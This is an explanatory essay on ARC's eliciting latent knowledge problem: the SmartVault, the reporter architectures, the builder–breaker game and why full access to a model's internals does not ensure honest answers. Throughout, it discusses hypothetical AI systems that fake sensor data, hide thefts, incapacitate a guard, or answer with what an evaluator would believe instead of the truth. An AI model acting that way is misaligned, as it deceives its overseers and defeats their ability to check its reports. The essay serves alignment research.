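# Why eliciting latent knowledge remained unsolved with full access to a model's internals

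## The problem: what a prediction model knows but its cameras do not show

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, posed the problem in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrated it with a story about a vault, tried a series of training methods on it, and found none that worked in every case they could imagine.

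In this setting, the overseer is the people who train the system and judge its answers, along with any AI help they have. They can read every number inside the network and change how it is trained, yet the problem stayed open. Four and a half years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defined the problem formally and proved that one broad class of training methods cannot guarantee honesty, but it offered no solution.

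"Latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. The 2021 report never quite specified whose view counts, and Friedl and colleagues settle the question with examples such as a drone that streams its camera and laser range-finder data to its operator. The operator receives the same data as the machine but cannot interpret the cloud of laser points, so the size and distance of an obstacle are latent for the operator, even though the machine can estimate both well.

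### The vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors, locks and traps. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but the equipment can be combined in too many ways for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's central model, the predictor, takes the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. People watch the forecasts and rate them, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

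A person can follow some of these sequences, such as closing a door on a thief, from start to finish. Many others are far too complicated to follow, including some that swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a simple case in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens, so the video looks perfect even though the pedestal is empty.

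The system need not be hostile to choose a plan that fakes the video. The search ranks plans by how the video looks, so faking it can score as well as stopping the thief, and may score higher. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), which tells an earlier version of the story, observes that a fabricated scene can look much better than any future the system could really bring about. In its example, the system changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody recognises, then sends a harmless-looking email that in fact enlists an outside attacker. Christiano thought something like this was likely eventually, but did not know when.

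### Why ARC wanted to ask

Suppose the predictor is accurate over many plans, including thefts that leave the lens clear, and it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has taken the real one. If it had ignored the photo on the lens, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. So its computation must have taken the photo into account, and in that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. One accurate forecast would not be enough to show this, since a crude predictor that always forecast a diamond would get the same case right.

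ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues work with informal signs. The strongest sign that a model knows a fact is that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and makes the model's predictions more accurate by doing so. The group expected people to dispute the definition only once someone had a much better method than any it knew of.

The obvious alternative is to add more cameras, perhaps watching one another, or to send a guard to look. ARC had nothing against extra sensors but did not want to depend on them, because they may stop being effective once the system's plans become sophisticated enough, and nobody can say in advance when that will be. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes his report itself. ARC also disliked that people would have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.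 Giving up on such systems would remove the danger, but if they turn out to be very effective, somebody will have strong reasons to build one.

A truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would avoid these problems. If the answer is no, the overseer rejects the plan without needing to understand how the theft would have worked. The search would then no longer favour plans that fool the camera, because fooling it would not lead to a good rating.

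### What is inside the predictor

The predictor is a neural network, which computes its predictions through a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. One weight might be the number by which a unit multiplies the brightness of a certain patch of the picture. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, such as the result of that multiplication for one frame. The weights and activations together make up the network's internals.

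The latent state consists of the activations in which the predictor represents what is happening, before it produces a forecast. In a talk titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gave the example of a video model, which may infer the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame, even though no single frame shows velocity.

To extract such facts, ARC adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internals and answers questions in plain language. In the simplest design, the reporter is a second "head" on the same network. Both heads share the computation that infers what is happening. One head then produces the video, and the other answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" with "yes" or "no".

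Real networks are too tangled to analyse on paper, so ARC's thought experiments put a Bayes net in their place. A Bayes net is a set of variables with probabilistic links between them. A small one for the vault might have variables for whether a thief gets in, whether the diamond is in the room, whether something covers the lens, and what the camera shows, with an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes what it has as input, namely the video so far (v₁) and the planned actions (a). It works out the probabilities of everything else and outputs those for the rest of the video (v₂). With z standing for all the hidden variables, the calculation is

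P(v₂ | v₁, a) = Σ_z P(v₂ | z, v₁, a) · P(z | v₁, a)

Summing over z hides from the owner whether the diamond is still in the room. Two plans, with invented numbers, illustrate this. The first bars the door and keeps the diamond in the room with probability 0.99, and the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one. The second lets the thief take the diamond and tape up a photo, which stays in place with probability 0.99. Both forecasts give probability 0.99 to a video with a diamond in it, but the probability that the diamond is in the room is 0.99 under the first plan and zero under the second. The predictor's distribution P(z | v₁, a) contains this difference, but the sum removes it from the forecast.

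ARC also models the human as a Bayes net, but with different variables from the predictor's. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The announcement *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between these two models of the world.

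Christiano and colleagues grant that no trained network is a tidy Bayes net. But they argue that parts of a real network's reasoning could well resemble inference in one, and that it would be strange for a good reporter to work on messy predictors and fail on this clean one. They accept that messiness could let a method work at larger scales before it fails. As a caricature, a method that works up to a billion parameters in the idealised case might work up to a trillion in a real system.

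### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests training methods in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker responds with a test case that describes how the predictor and the humans might reason. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new scenario; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

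In the first round, the builder suggests training the reporter only on easy scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see, in the hope that the reporter will also answer honestly about hard scenes. The breaker points out that a reporter that only predicts what a person would conclude from the video does as well as an honest one on every easy scene.

The builder's reply can defeat a failure story. Christiano once proposed a story in which an AI forecasts video by simulating the world atom by atom. The story failed because the simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation, which is impossible at that level of detail. He then weakened the assumption, so that the AI reasons about some things roughly but still in terms finer than human concepts or foreign to them. The failure could still occur under this assumption, and he has since treated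 it as a real possibility.

A counterexample counts only if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer that the model knows is wrong. The breaker therefore has to argue that the model understands the question, and it is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical about diamonds and rooms. Missing a quick swap of the diamond for a fake is a clear error, but missing the replacement of its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could dispute whether the original is still there. The usual evidence that the model knows better is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event that the reporter says did not happen.

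The scenario can be improbable, but it must be consistent with what people know about the world and about machine learning. Christiano and colleagues still exclude some contrived cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think ordinary training techniques would deal with them.

### Only plain questions

The errors must be undisputed because ARC limits the problem to what it calls "narrow" elicitation. The reporter has to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who understood the events. For example, it has to answer whether the diamond is in the room, but not whether an alien form of life matters morally, or any question that would require teaching people new concepts.

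Two cases of tampering with a person's brain show what ARC does and doesn't require of a reporter. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. The reporter may attribute his answer to chance, since people have no deeper account of such choices anyway. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered it. A good reporter must not say that he learned it at school, because that is now false, but it doesn't have to explain the machine. ARC wants the reporter to distinguish the ordinary history behind a normal-looking scene from histories in which somebody worked to make it look normal.

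Christiano and his co-authors saw a good chance that this much would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people can verify that they are alive, unharmed and free to go on learning, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. That hope rests on further assumptions, including that an AI can keep people safe using fairly few resources while it pursues complicated plans. The failures that ARC found concern whether a diamond is in a room, so they do not depend on that hope or its assumptions.

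### Why the worst case

ARC rejected a method as soon as it found one plausible scenario in which the method would fail, a standard few engineers would accept. It did so mainly because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outwit people could fail soon after they become able to, with little warning and no time to develop another. The standard was also convenient, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice. A researcher can therefore consider many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

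Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates three reasons for assuming the worst that people tend to confuse here. The first is that a solution that works in the worst case works everywhere. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every line for this reason, though most lines have none, and ARC's attitude is similar. The second is that something is optimising against you, in which case fixing most of the weaknesses achieves little. The third is a fear that most of the models training could produce are bad. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not search for the most harmful model, so this third reason depends on how common bad models are rather than on whether any exist.

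In the vault, the search over plans is an optimiser, so if the reporter wrongly answers "yes" for even a few plans, a strong search can find them. The training that produces the reporter is not adversarial in this way. A bad reporter that training could produce, but almost never would, still lets the breaker win the game, even though it might never cause a problem in practice. A counterexample in ARC's sense therefore shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how likely it is to fail.

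The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that by working this way it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Christiano thought the risk was worth taking. In the 2021 report he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of enough progress within a year to change the outlook. When he returned to lead ARC in 2026, its researchers were looking for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave (Christiano, 2026, *returning to arc*).

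## What full access to the internals grants and what it leaves out

The overseer's full access to the network follows from how Christiano and colleagues define the problem in an appendix to the 2021 report, though they never state it outright.

The definition begins with an ordinary training run, which has an architecture M_θ (the layout of a network with weights θ), a loss ℒ(M_θ) that measures how badly the network does its task, and an optimizer that searches for the weights θ* with the lowest loss. The trained network is the "unaligned benchmark", roughly what a developer who cared only about performance would build. Its task might be to forecast video or to act in the world for a reward.

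A solution to ELK consists of a new architecture and a new way of training it. The new network takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs as the old one, except that at the end it can also answer a question Q in plain language. The new training may use a different loss from the start, or it may first produce the benchmark and then adjust it. The finished network must satisfy three conditions:

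1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as the benchmark's.
3. When somebody does ask, it gives no answer A that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer A′.

Without the condition on the loss, a network that had learned nothing about the vault would be a valid but useless solution, because its answers could never contradict what it had learned.

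The overseer designs the architecture and chooses the loss, so they can connect the reporter to any activation and make training depend on anything they can compute from the weights and activations. The definition also doesn't stop them from running the network on thousands of invented scenes or keeping a copy from every stage of training.

Training the honest system may use only a little more computation than training the benchmark did, and ideally the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's own. ARC calls a method that meets this requirement "competitive". If the honest system costs far more than the benchmark, somebody will have a strong incentive to build the benchmark instead.

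The limit on cost rules out many methods that full access would otherwise allow. A person reading one weight per second would need more than 30,000 years to read a trillion of them. AI assistants could read faster but might still cost too much. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could plausibly cost much more to train. If it did, a method that needed such explanations would exceed the limit even if its answers were honest.

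### Training a reporter on the latent state

To make the access concrete, the 2021 report works through a predictor built as a variational autoencoder. This is a kind of network that learns to summarise a scene as a list of numbers, z, and to reconstruct the scene from them. Here z is the latent state. As before, v₁ is the video so far, a is the planned sequence of actions and v₂ is the rest of the video. The network has three parts:

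- p_θ(z | v₁, a) gives the probabilities of different latent states before the outcome is known.
- q_θ(z | v₁, a, v₂) gives their probabilities once the network has the rest of the video as well.
- p_θ(v₂ | z) turns a latent state into a forecast of the video.

Training minimises

ℒ(θ) = KL( q_θ(z | v₁, a, v₂) ‖ p_θ(z | v₁, a) ) − E_{z∼q} [ log p_θ(v₂ | z) ]

The KL divergence in the first term measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so this term is large when the outcome differs from what the network had predicted. The second term is large when z leaves out something needed to reconstruct the video. To keep both small, the network has to put into z whatever facts about the room help to predict the camera's picture. (The report's own pseudocode swaps p and q in this loss, apparently by accident. The formula here is the standard one, which its text names.)

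The reporter R has weights of its own, φ, and its training minimises a different loss:

ℒ_R(φ) = E [ ℓ_H(v₁, a, v₂, Q, R_φ(Q, z)) ] + λ · penalty

E is an average over many rounds of the same procedure. Each round uses a recorded scene, with the video before, the actions and the video after. A person looks at the whole recording and asks a question Q that they think has a clear answer. The network samples a latent state z from q_θ, using the whole recording, and the reporter answers Q from z. The person then scores the answer with ℓ_H, which is zero for a good answer and positive for a bad one. The last term lets the overseer penalise features of the reporter other than its answers, such as its size, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

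Christiano and colleagues suggest a forgiving way to score the reporter's answers. The person compares each answer with an alternative and gives it a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter then incurs no loss for wording an answer differently than the person would have.

Each z that the network draws describes one definite course of events, so the reporter only needs to answer "yes" or "no". When the system considers a plan it has not carried out, it has no v₂ to look at, but it can draw many latent states from p_θ(z | v₁, a) and ask the reporter the same question about each one. If it drew 1,000 latent states for each of the two invented plans from the previous section, an honest reporter asked whether the diamond is in the room would answer "yes" about 990 times under the plan that bars the door. It would never answer "yes" under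 the plan that lets the thief tape up a photo, although about 990 of the predicted videos would show a diamond.

The arrangement is weak because ℓ_H depends on the scene, the question and the answer, but not on the latent state z. The reporter can read z, while the person who scores it judges from the recording. Showing that person z would not help much, since it is a column of unlabelled numbers. Internal access therefore gives the reporter more information but does not change the training signal, and a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video can score as well as an honest one.

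### Behaviour, activations and training

The table separates three degrees of access that people often confuse when they talk about seeing inside a model. Each row adds to the powers in the row above, and ELK grants everything in the last row.

| The overseer can | Use in the vault | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| See only the reporter's answers | Catch a wrong answer about a theft that the video makes obvious | Which of two reporters is honest, if they agree on every question that people can check |
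| Also read activations | Find out whether "yes" depends on the numbers that encode the finished video or on numbers computed earlier | What any of those numbers stands for |
| Also shape the training | Make it costly for a reporter to rely on the finished video | Whether that cost favours the honest reporter in every predictor |

ARC thought an overseer who could see only answers had little chance of success. Many different reporters would score well in training, and some of them would behave badly on scenes unlike the training ones. Two reporters that give the same answers to every training question get identical scores, so the scores can't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that a method probably has to use the reporter's parameters and the computation it performs, as well as its behaviour. This is an argument for having internal access, but it doesn't show that a rule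 for using the access exists, and the penalties they went on to try all ran into problems.

### What the overseer has to do without

The overseer lacks both a large budget and correct answers to the questions that matter most. Christiano and colleagues say it would help to have a set of scenes in which the video would fool a person but another source revealed what had happened. People can stage a few of these, for instance by hiding the diamond themselves and labelling the recording. But the dangerous plans exploit something nobody on the overseer's side understands, so nobody can label those scenes correctly.

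The overseer also isn't told what the activations mean. In an easy case, one unit in the network might represent the presence of the diamond, and a person who knew which unit it was could look at it. But the overseer doesn't know which unit to look at, and there may be no such unit. The 2021 report gives only an intuitive account of what a correct translation from activations to human concepts would be. The predictor's variables and the variables in a person's head both correspond in some way to the real world, which is why both make good predictions. An honest reporter would translate from the predictor's variables to the world, and from the world to the person's concepts. The report says it has no precise rule for constructing this translation, or even a general reason to expect that the translation exists. It relies on examples in which the right translation is obvious.

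Finally, the overseer has to settle on a method before knowing how the predictor reasons. This is the demand that makes full access so much less useful than it sounds, and it comes down to the order of two quantifiers. ARC wants

there is a method T such that, for every plausible predictor M, T(M) is an honest reporter for M.

A much weaker claim reverses the order:

for every plausible predictor M, there is an honest reporter R for M.

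The weaker claim could be true but useless. The report gives the example of a reporter that tests for the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor are equal. Someone who already knew this was the right test could write an honest reporter in one line of code. On another predictor, where those variables stand for something else, the same line would produce nonsense.

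The method T may examine each predictor in full detail and can produce a different reporter for each, but its procedure for finding a reporter must stay the same. In the example, T would have to identify variables 38 and 187 in the first predictor and their counterparts in the second, without anyone pointing them out. Preparing separate methods for different kinds of predictor doesn't remove this requirement, because the overseer would then need a reliable rule for telling the kinds apart, and the methods combined with that rule form a single method.

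In ARC's game, the builder names a method before the breaker chooses the predictor, so the method has to work for any predictor the breaker might choose. If the breaker moved first, the builder could study one finished network for years and tailor a reporter to it. Researchers who examine the internals of real networks are closer to that position, because they study predictors that have already been trained and hope their methods will carry over to later ones. They may well succeed without meeting ARC's standard if gradient descent tends to produce networks that are alike in the ways those methods depend on.

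### When a model counts as knowing

All of this depends on being able to say that the model "knew" better. Christiano and colleagues list seven signs instead of giving a definition. When all seven appear together, they make a compelling case that the model knew. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy. The predictor forecasts the slightly duller sparkle of glass, which the owner doesn't notice. When the owner asks whether the diamond is in the room, the reporter answers "yes" (A), although the better answer is "no" (A′).

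| Sign that the model knows A′ is better | The glass copy |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world, here and in the training examples | Whether the diamond is in the room is not a matter of definition |
| A and A′ are very different | They are "yes" and "no" |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | People know that a diamond is visible on camera and that it sparkles |
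| The model understands how people use the words, and answers correctly where people can tell and a correct answer lowers its loss | It can predict what people would say about imaginary thefts and fakes, and it reports obvious thefts |
| The best output depends on the fact | Diamond and glass scatter light differently, so the best forecast differs too |
| Some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model's loss is lower because it does | Some activations differ between diamond and glass, and they make the forecasts more accurate |
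| On this particular input, that feature gives the output a much lower loss than it would have if A were the better answer | The forecast of a duller sparkle would be less accurate if the real diamond were still there |

If the photo taped over the lens is perfect, an accurate forecast of the camera's picture is weaker evidence than it first seems that the predictor knows about the theft. The picture is the same whether the diamond is in the thief's pack or still on its pedestal behind the photo. The forecast would be just as accurate either way, so it fails the last test in the table. The argument that the predictor knows then has to rest on the other signs, above all on activations that follow the diamond in ordinary scenes and change when it is removed in this one. That is still a good argument, and ARC does not require all seven signs for knowledge.

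Christiano and colleagues also say that they don't know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary case. The overseer can read every activation and still have no way to detect knowledge, so the overseer has to rely on human judgment. Christiano and colleagues call this unsatisfying, but point out that the methods they had examined failed in cases where there was little doubt about what the model knew.

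A predictor might also save computation by no longer tracking the real diamond. Suppose a plan permanently feeds every sensor the picture it would have shown if the system had done nothing. From then on, the real diamond's position affects no forecast, so an efficient predictor could reuse the variables that tracked it to represent the diamond in the false picture. A reporter that translated those variables perfectly would then answer that the diamond is on its pedestal. Under the definition of ELK, this is not a failure, because the predictor has no better information to report, even though the owner may have lost the diamond.

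The owner could still ask whether anything has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to track this, since its shortcut is safe only if the false picture never ends. A subtler plan would build a second AI, smarter than the predictor, to do the tampering. The predictor might then foresee only that the video will look normal, without working out how, and the owner would need to ask whether the plan creates such an AI. In each of these cases, some question would expose the plan, but the owner has to think of it.

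### A planner that knows more than the predictor

If a separate component chooses the plans, it might contain knowledge that the predictor lacks. This can't happen in the simplest version of the SmartVault, because it searches for plans by brute force, so all its knowledge of the vault is in the predictor and the model that imitates human ratings.

A more capable system would include a planner trained to propose promising actions. The planner might learn about a flaw in the camera's software and build a plan around it, while the predictor, given only the finished list of actions, fails to recognise what they are for. Similarly, a student who has copied an essay knows where it came from, but a teacher who sees only the essay may not be able to tell. An honest reporter attached to the predictor would then be unable to reveal the plan's purpose, because the predictor does not know it. Christiano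 and colleagues say in a note that ELK would need to be applied to any such learned component as well, but they left this out because they did not think it changed the basic picture.

To meet the objection, a developer could build the planner, the predictor and the reporter as small heads on one large network. The shared layers would take in any number of actions chosen so far, and the planner's head would add the next one. Most of the planner's knowledge would then be in layers that the reporter can read. The overseer could also give the reporter the weights and activations of the planner's head, to cover whatever knowledge remains there.

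The formal definition allows ELK to be applied to the planner as well as the predictor, but doesn't require it. The definition covers any network that has gained knowledge while lowering its loss, including one that acts for a reward. An overseer who applies ELK only to the predictor, and takes plans from a planner someone else trained, can satisfy all three conditions and still approve a plan whose purpose only the planner knows.

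## The reporter that simulates the human

A reporter can answer every training question correctly without using most of what the predictor has inferred. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter the human simulator. They hope to get a different reporter, which they call the direct translator. The two read different parts of the predictor's internals.

### Two ways to answer the same question

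Suppose the owner asks where the diamond is. The owner has a single variable for its location, while the predictor has a variable for each point in space.

The direct translator answers in three steps:

1. It reads the values that the predictor has inferred for its own variables, including those that describe things off camera.
2. It applies a function to those values to fill in each variable in the human's model. Here it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to the place where that point lies.
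3. It answers the question from the human variables that a person would have used.

The human simulator also ends by answering from the human variables, but it fills them in differently:

1. It reads only the video so far, the planned actions and the predicted rest of the video. If it receives the latent state instead of the finished video, it can compute the video from that.
2. It works out what a person who had seen all this would conclude, by running inference in the human's Bayes net.
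3. It answers the question from the result.

In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an earlier post, Christiano wrote down an idealised form of the human's answer. If ω is everything the person observes and s is a state of the world as the person models it, then

HumanAnswer(Q, ω) = Answer(Q, P(s | ω))

The human simulator answers a question Q from what a person would believe, while the direct translator answers it from what a person ought to believe. The translator computes Answer(Q, f(z)), where f translates the latent state z into the human's terms.

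Christiano and colleagues write out both reporters in full for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the counts with a short list of objects. One of these, called D, has five live cells and moves diagonally. Let c be a possible history of the cells, n(c) the counts it produces, and h a history of objects as people imagine it. Asked for the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the two reporters compute

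translator: Σ_c P(c) · [c has the five-cell pattern there]

simulator: Σ_c P(c) · Σ_h P_human(h | n(c)) · [h has a D there]

where a bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the simulator's formula, the cells matter only through the counts. A motionless pattern of five live cells produces the same counts as a D that is still inside the block, so the simulator gives the same answer for both. The translator tells them apart.

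In the vault, the reporters disagree only when a theft is hidden. The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Scene | Predicted video | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 for both |
| Obvious theft | A thief carrying the diamond away | No | No | No | 0 for both |
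| Hidden theft | A diamond on the pedestal, because a photo covers the lens | None, because nobody can tell | No | Yes | Not in training |

On a training set of 700 safe scenes and 300 obvious thefts, each reporter would answer all 1,000 questions correctly. But if training produced the simulator, the owner would again be rewarding plans that fool the camera.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the name "human simulator" wrongly suggests a reporter that wants to please people. A network trained only on questions and correct answers, with no predictor attached, would probably learn to work out the answers, since predicting what people think would only add a step. It would still fail on questions too hard for any person, because its training never taught it how to answer them. A reporter can fail in the same way if it learns to reason about the scene on its own instead of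 looking up the answer in the predictor. Its reasoning need not exactly match a person's. On this reading, the reporter's structure is what matters, and even a reporter that aimed only at the truth could miss the hidden theft.

This reading fits best when the labels contain no mistakes. According to the essay, the more human biases show up in the labels, the more likely a network is to learn to predict people instead.

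### The argument, step by step

The argument that full access to the internals is not enough has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The labels come from people's judgments about the video and the actions.
2. On every training question, the direct translator and the human simulator both give the answer that people judge to be right.
3. A reporter with access to the predictor's internals can compute either one's answers.
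4. Nothing in the training loss separates the two.
5. Training may therefore select either.

Internal access matters in the third premise, where it helps both reporters. Without it, the direct translator would have nothing to translate. The simulator mainly needs the predicted video, which is also among the internals, so giving the reporter more activations does not rule out the simulator. Hiding the finished video would not rule it out either, because the reporter could compute the video from the predictor's latent state, as the predictor does.

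Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this argument using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the policies "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" work equally well in training. They give different labels on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

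In the proof, Y is the truth, E is the evaluator's verdict and D is the agent's answer. One reward function is 1 when D is the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, and the other is 1 when D = E. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same policies maximise both. An agent that tries to agree with the evaluator therefore does perfectly in training but gives wrong answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong. If the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce this one.

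The theorem assumes much of what a critic would dispute. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may return either agent, which is close to the fourth premise. The proof shows what follows from indifference, but not that gradient descent is indifferent. It also doesn't rule out methods that choose between agents by inspecting their internals, which ELK allows.

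### Attempts to get better labels

The natural way to attack the first premise is to find correct labels for scenes whose video fools people, since the simulator would get those scenes wrong. Christiano and colleagues try three ways to find such labels. Each works against one simulator, but a stronger simulator or another obstacle remains.

One person could operate the vault and try to fool a second person who watches the video. The operator, who knows what happened, then labels the recording. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. The observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning gets this scene wrong.

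However, the operator's idea came from the same model of the world that the observer has, and the observer would have understood it if told. A stronger simulator could therefore search the human model more thoroughly than any person does and check for all hundred flaws. Some inference problems are too hard for any computer, so the search cannot be perfect, but it may not need to be. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the hacked camera will show a normal scene, it has presumably detected the flaw, and a reporter that uses the human model as well as it can should find it too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the direct translator also gets the scene wrong. In both cases, the operator's labels no longer favour the direct translator.

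Then the vault's AI finds an attack that relies on physics no person knows. Transistor activity that looks harmless corrupts the computer's memory. Even a perfect search of the human model would not reveal the attack, so the stronger simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

A reporter trained on operators' labels might predict what the operator of this plan would say and still not reveal the attack, although one might expect the operator to know about it. Christiano and colleagues argue that the operator would be as surprised as the observer, because a human could only have stumbled on such an attack by luck. They admit that luck is not the most likely explanation for such a scene, but they find it plausible that a model would generalise as if the operator had been lucky, having never seen anything so improbable. The most likely explanation might be that somebody has killed the operator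 and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

**Labels from people with AI help.** AI assistants could teach people the physics they don't know, so that an operator could stage attacks that use it. Researchers have proposed ways to train such assistants safely, including iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces people can check. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work. A reporter that simulates only people's original understanding would then give wrong answers about the staged attacks.

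The obstacle is ARC's limit on computation. Gradient descent and science acquire knowledge in different ways, so assistants may not be able to bring people up to the predictor's level with little more computation than it took to train the predictor. If they can't, a simulator that reasons with the best understanding people could reach within that limit will match every label but miss any attack that relies on knowledge beyond that understanding. The builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, using a similar amount of computation, but Christiano and colleagues did not see how to show this.

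Many entries in the 2022 prize contest also relied on AI assistants. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that the simulator ARC has in mind already imitates the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train the next. Such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to select, or it might answer every question correctly. ARC said that showing any of this would take a new argument.

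Imitative generalization uses machine learning to find a better model of the world for people to adopt before they label data. It considers possible changes to the human's Bayes net, learns how a person with AI help would make predictions after adopting each one, and searches for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. An operator who adopted the resulting model could, in principle, know whatever gradient descent can discover within the compute budget, so their labels would defeat the simulator that was limited to what science can teach. But the best model might have no variable for a diamond, and then a person who adopted it could label only the video.

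Some contestants proposed getting the truth from simulated worlds, where the programmer knows what happened in every scene. ARC replied that nobody knows how to build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, so a predictor trained only on them would perform worse than one trained on the real world. If the predictor were trained on both, the reporter might translate honestly in simulations and imitate people in the real world. Using machine learning to build the simulations would raise the same problem, because somebody would have to find out what the learned simulator knows.

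### Extrapolating to a better evaluator

Another family of entries used a series of evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on, each more careful or better informed than the last. The overseer trains the reporter on the judgments of the first N and hopes that it extrapolates to the truth. But the reporter might learn to imitate a single evaluator H(M), somewhat better than any in training, who still misses some kinds of tampering. If imitating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training favours the translator.

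The overseer could tag each judgment with the number n of the evaluator who made it. To do well, the reporter would then have to reproduce each evaluator's particular errors, which H(M) alone would not do. Ideally, it would learn how judgments improve with n, so the overseer could ask for a very large n. ARC objects that the simplest way to fit tagged data is probably to model the process that produced it. If the overseer asks for an n that this process could never produce, the most likely explanation for that number might be some accident, and the reporter's answer could be useless.

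*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) tested something close to the tagged version on small language models. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. During training, it received a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for endorsing one. Each prompt carried a label showing how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and this label was set to zero in the test. The rate of false endorsements averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine training runs failed to learn the intended behaviour.

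A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for an "unbiased" answer. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without the labels and 82.0% before the slanted training.

Both tests are much easier than the vault problem. Whenever s was below 1, the reward favoured correcting the user, so the training data included evaluators who preferred the truth. The political model was more even-handed before the experiment began. In the vault problem, nobody can collect data from an evaluator who sees through a theft that fools every person, or check the model's answers against that evaluator's.

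### When a label is wrong

If someone mistakenly labels a hidden theft "yes", the translator's correct answer counts as an error, while the simulator's answer matches the label. People produced the labels, so imitating people, including their mistakes, is in a sense the correct way to predict those labels.

The loss from the previous section shows how much error the overseer can afford. Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong in ways the simulator reproduces, that each costs the translator a loss of 1, and that λ sets the weight of a penalty p on the reporter. The two average losses are

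translator: ε + λ · p_translator

simulator: λ · p_simulator

Training favours the translator only if ε < λ · (p_simulator − p_translator). If both receive the same penalty, any ε above zero favours the simulator. In a discussion of *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano therefore wrote that the two policies probably need exactly equal losses. He suggested using the forgiving comparison of answers described in the previous section to achieve this.

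Random mistakes do less harm. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, on some training distribution, the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth:

argmax_y P(E = y | what the agent observes) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | what the agent observes)

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally in training is a simulator. With perfect labels, an optimal agent may be a simulator but doesn't have to be. A rater who is fooled every time a photo is taped over a lens makes learnable mistakes. Pressing the wrong button at random 5% of the time doesn't count, because the most likely verdict is still the true one.

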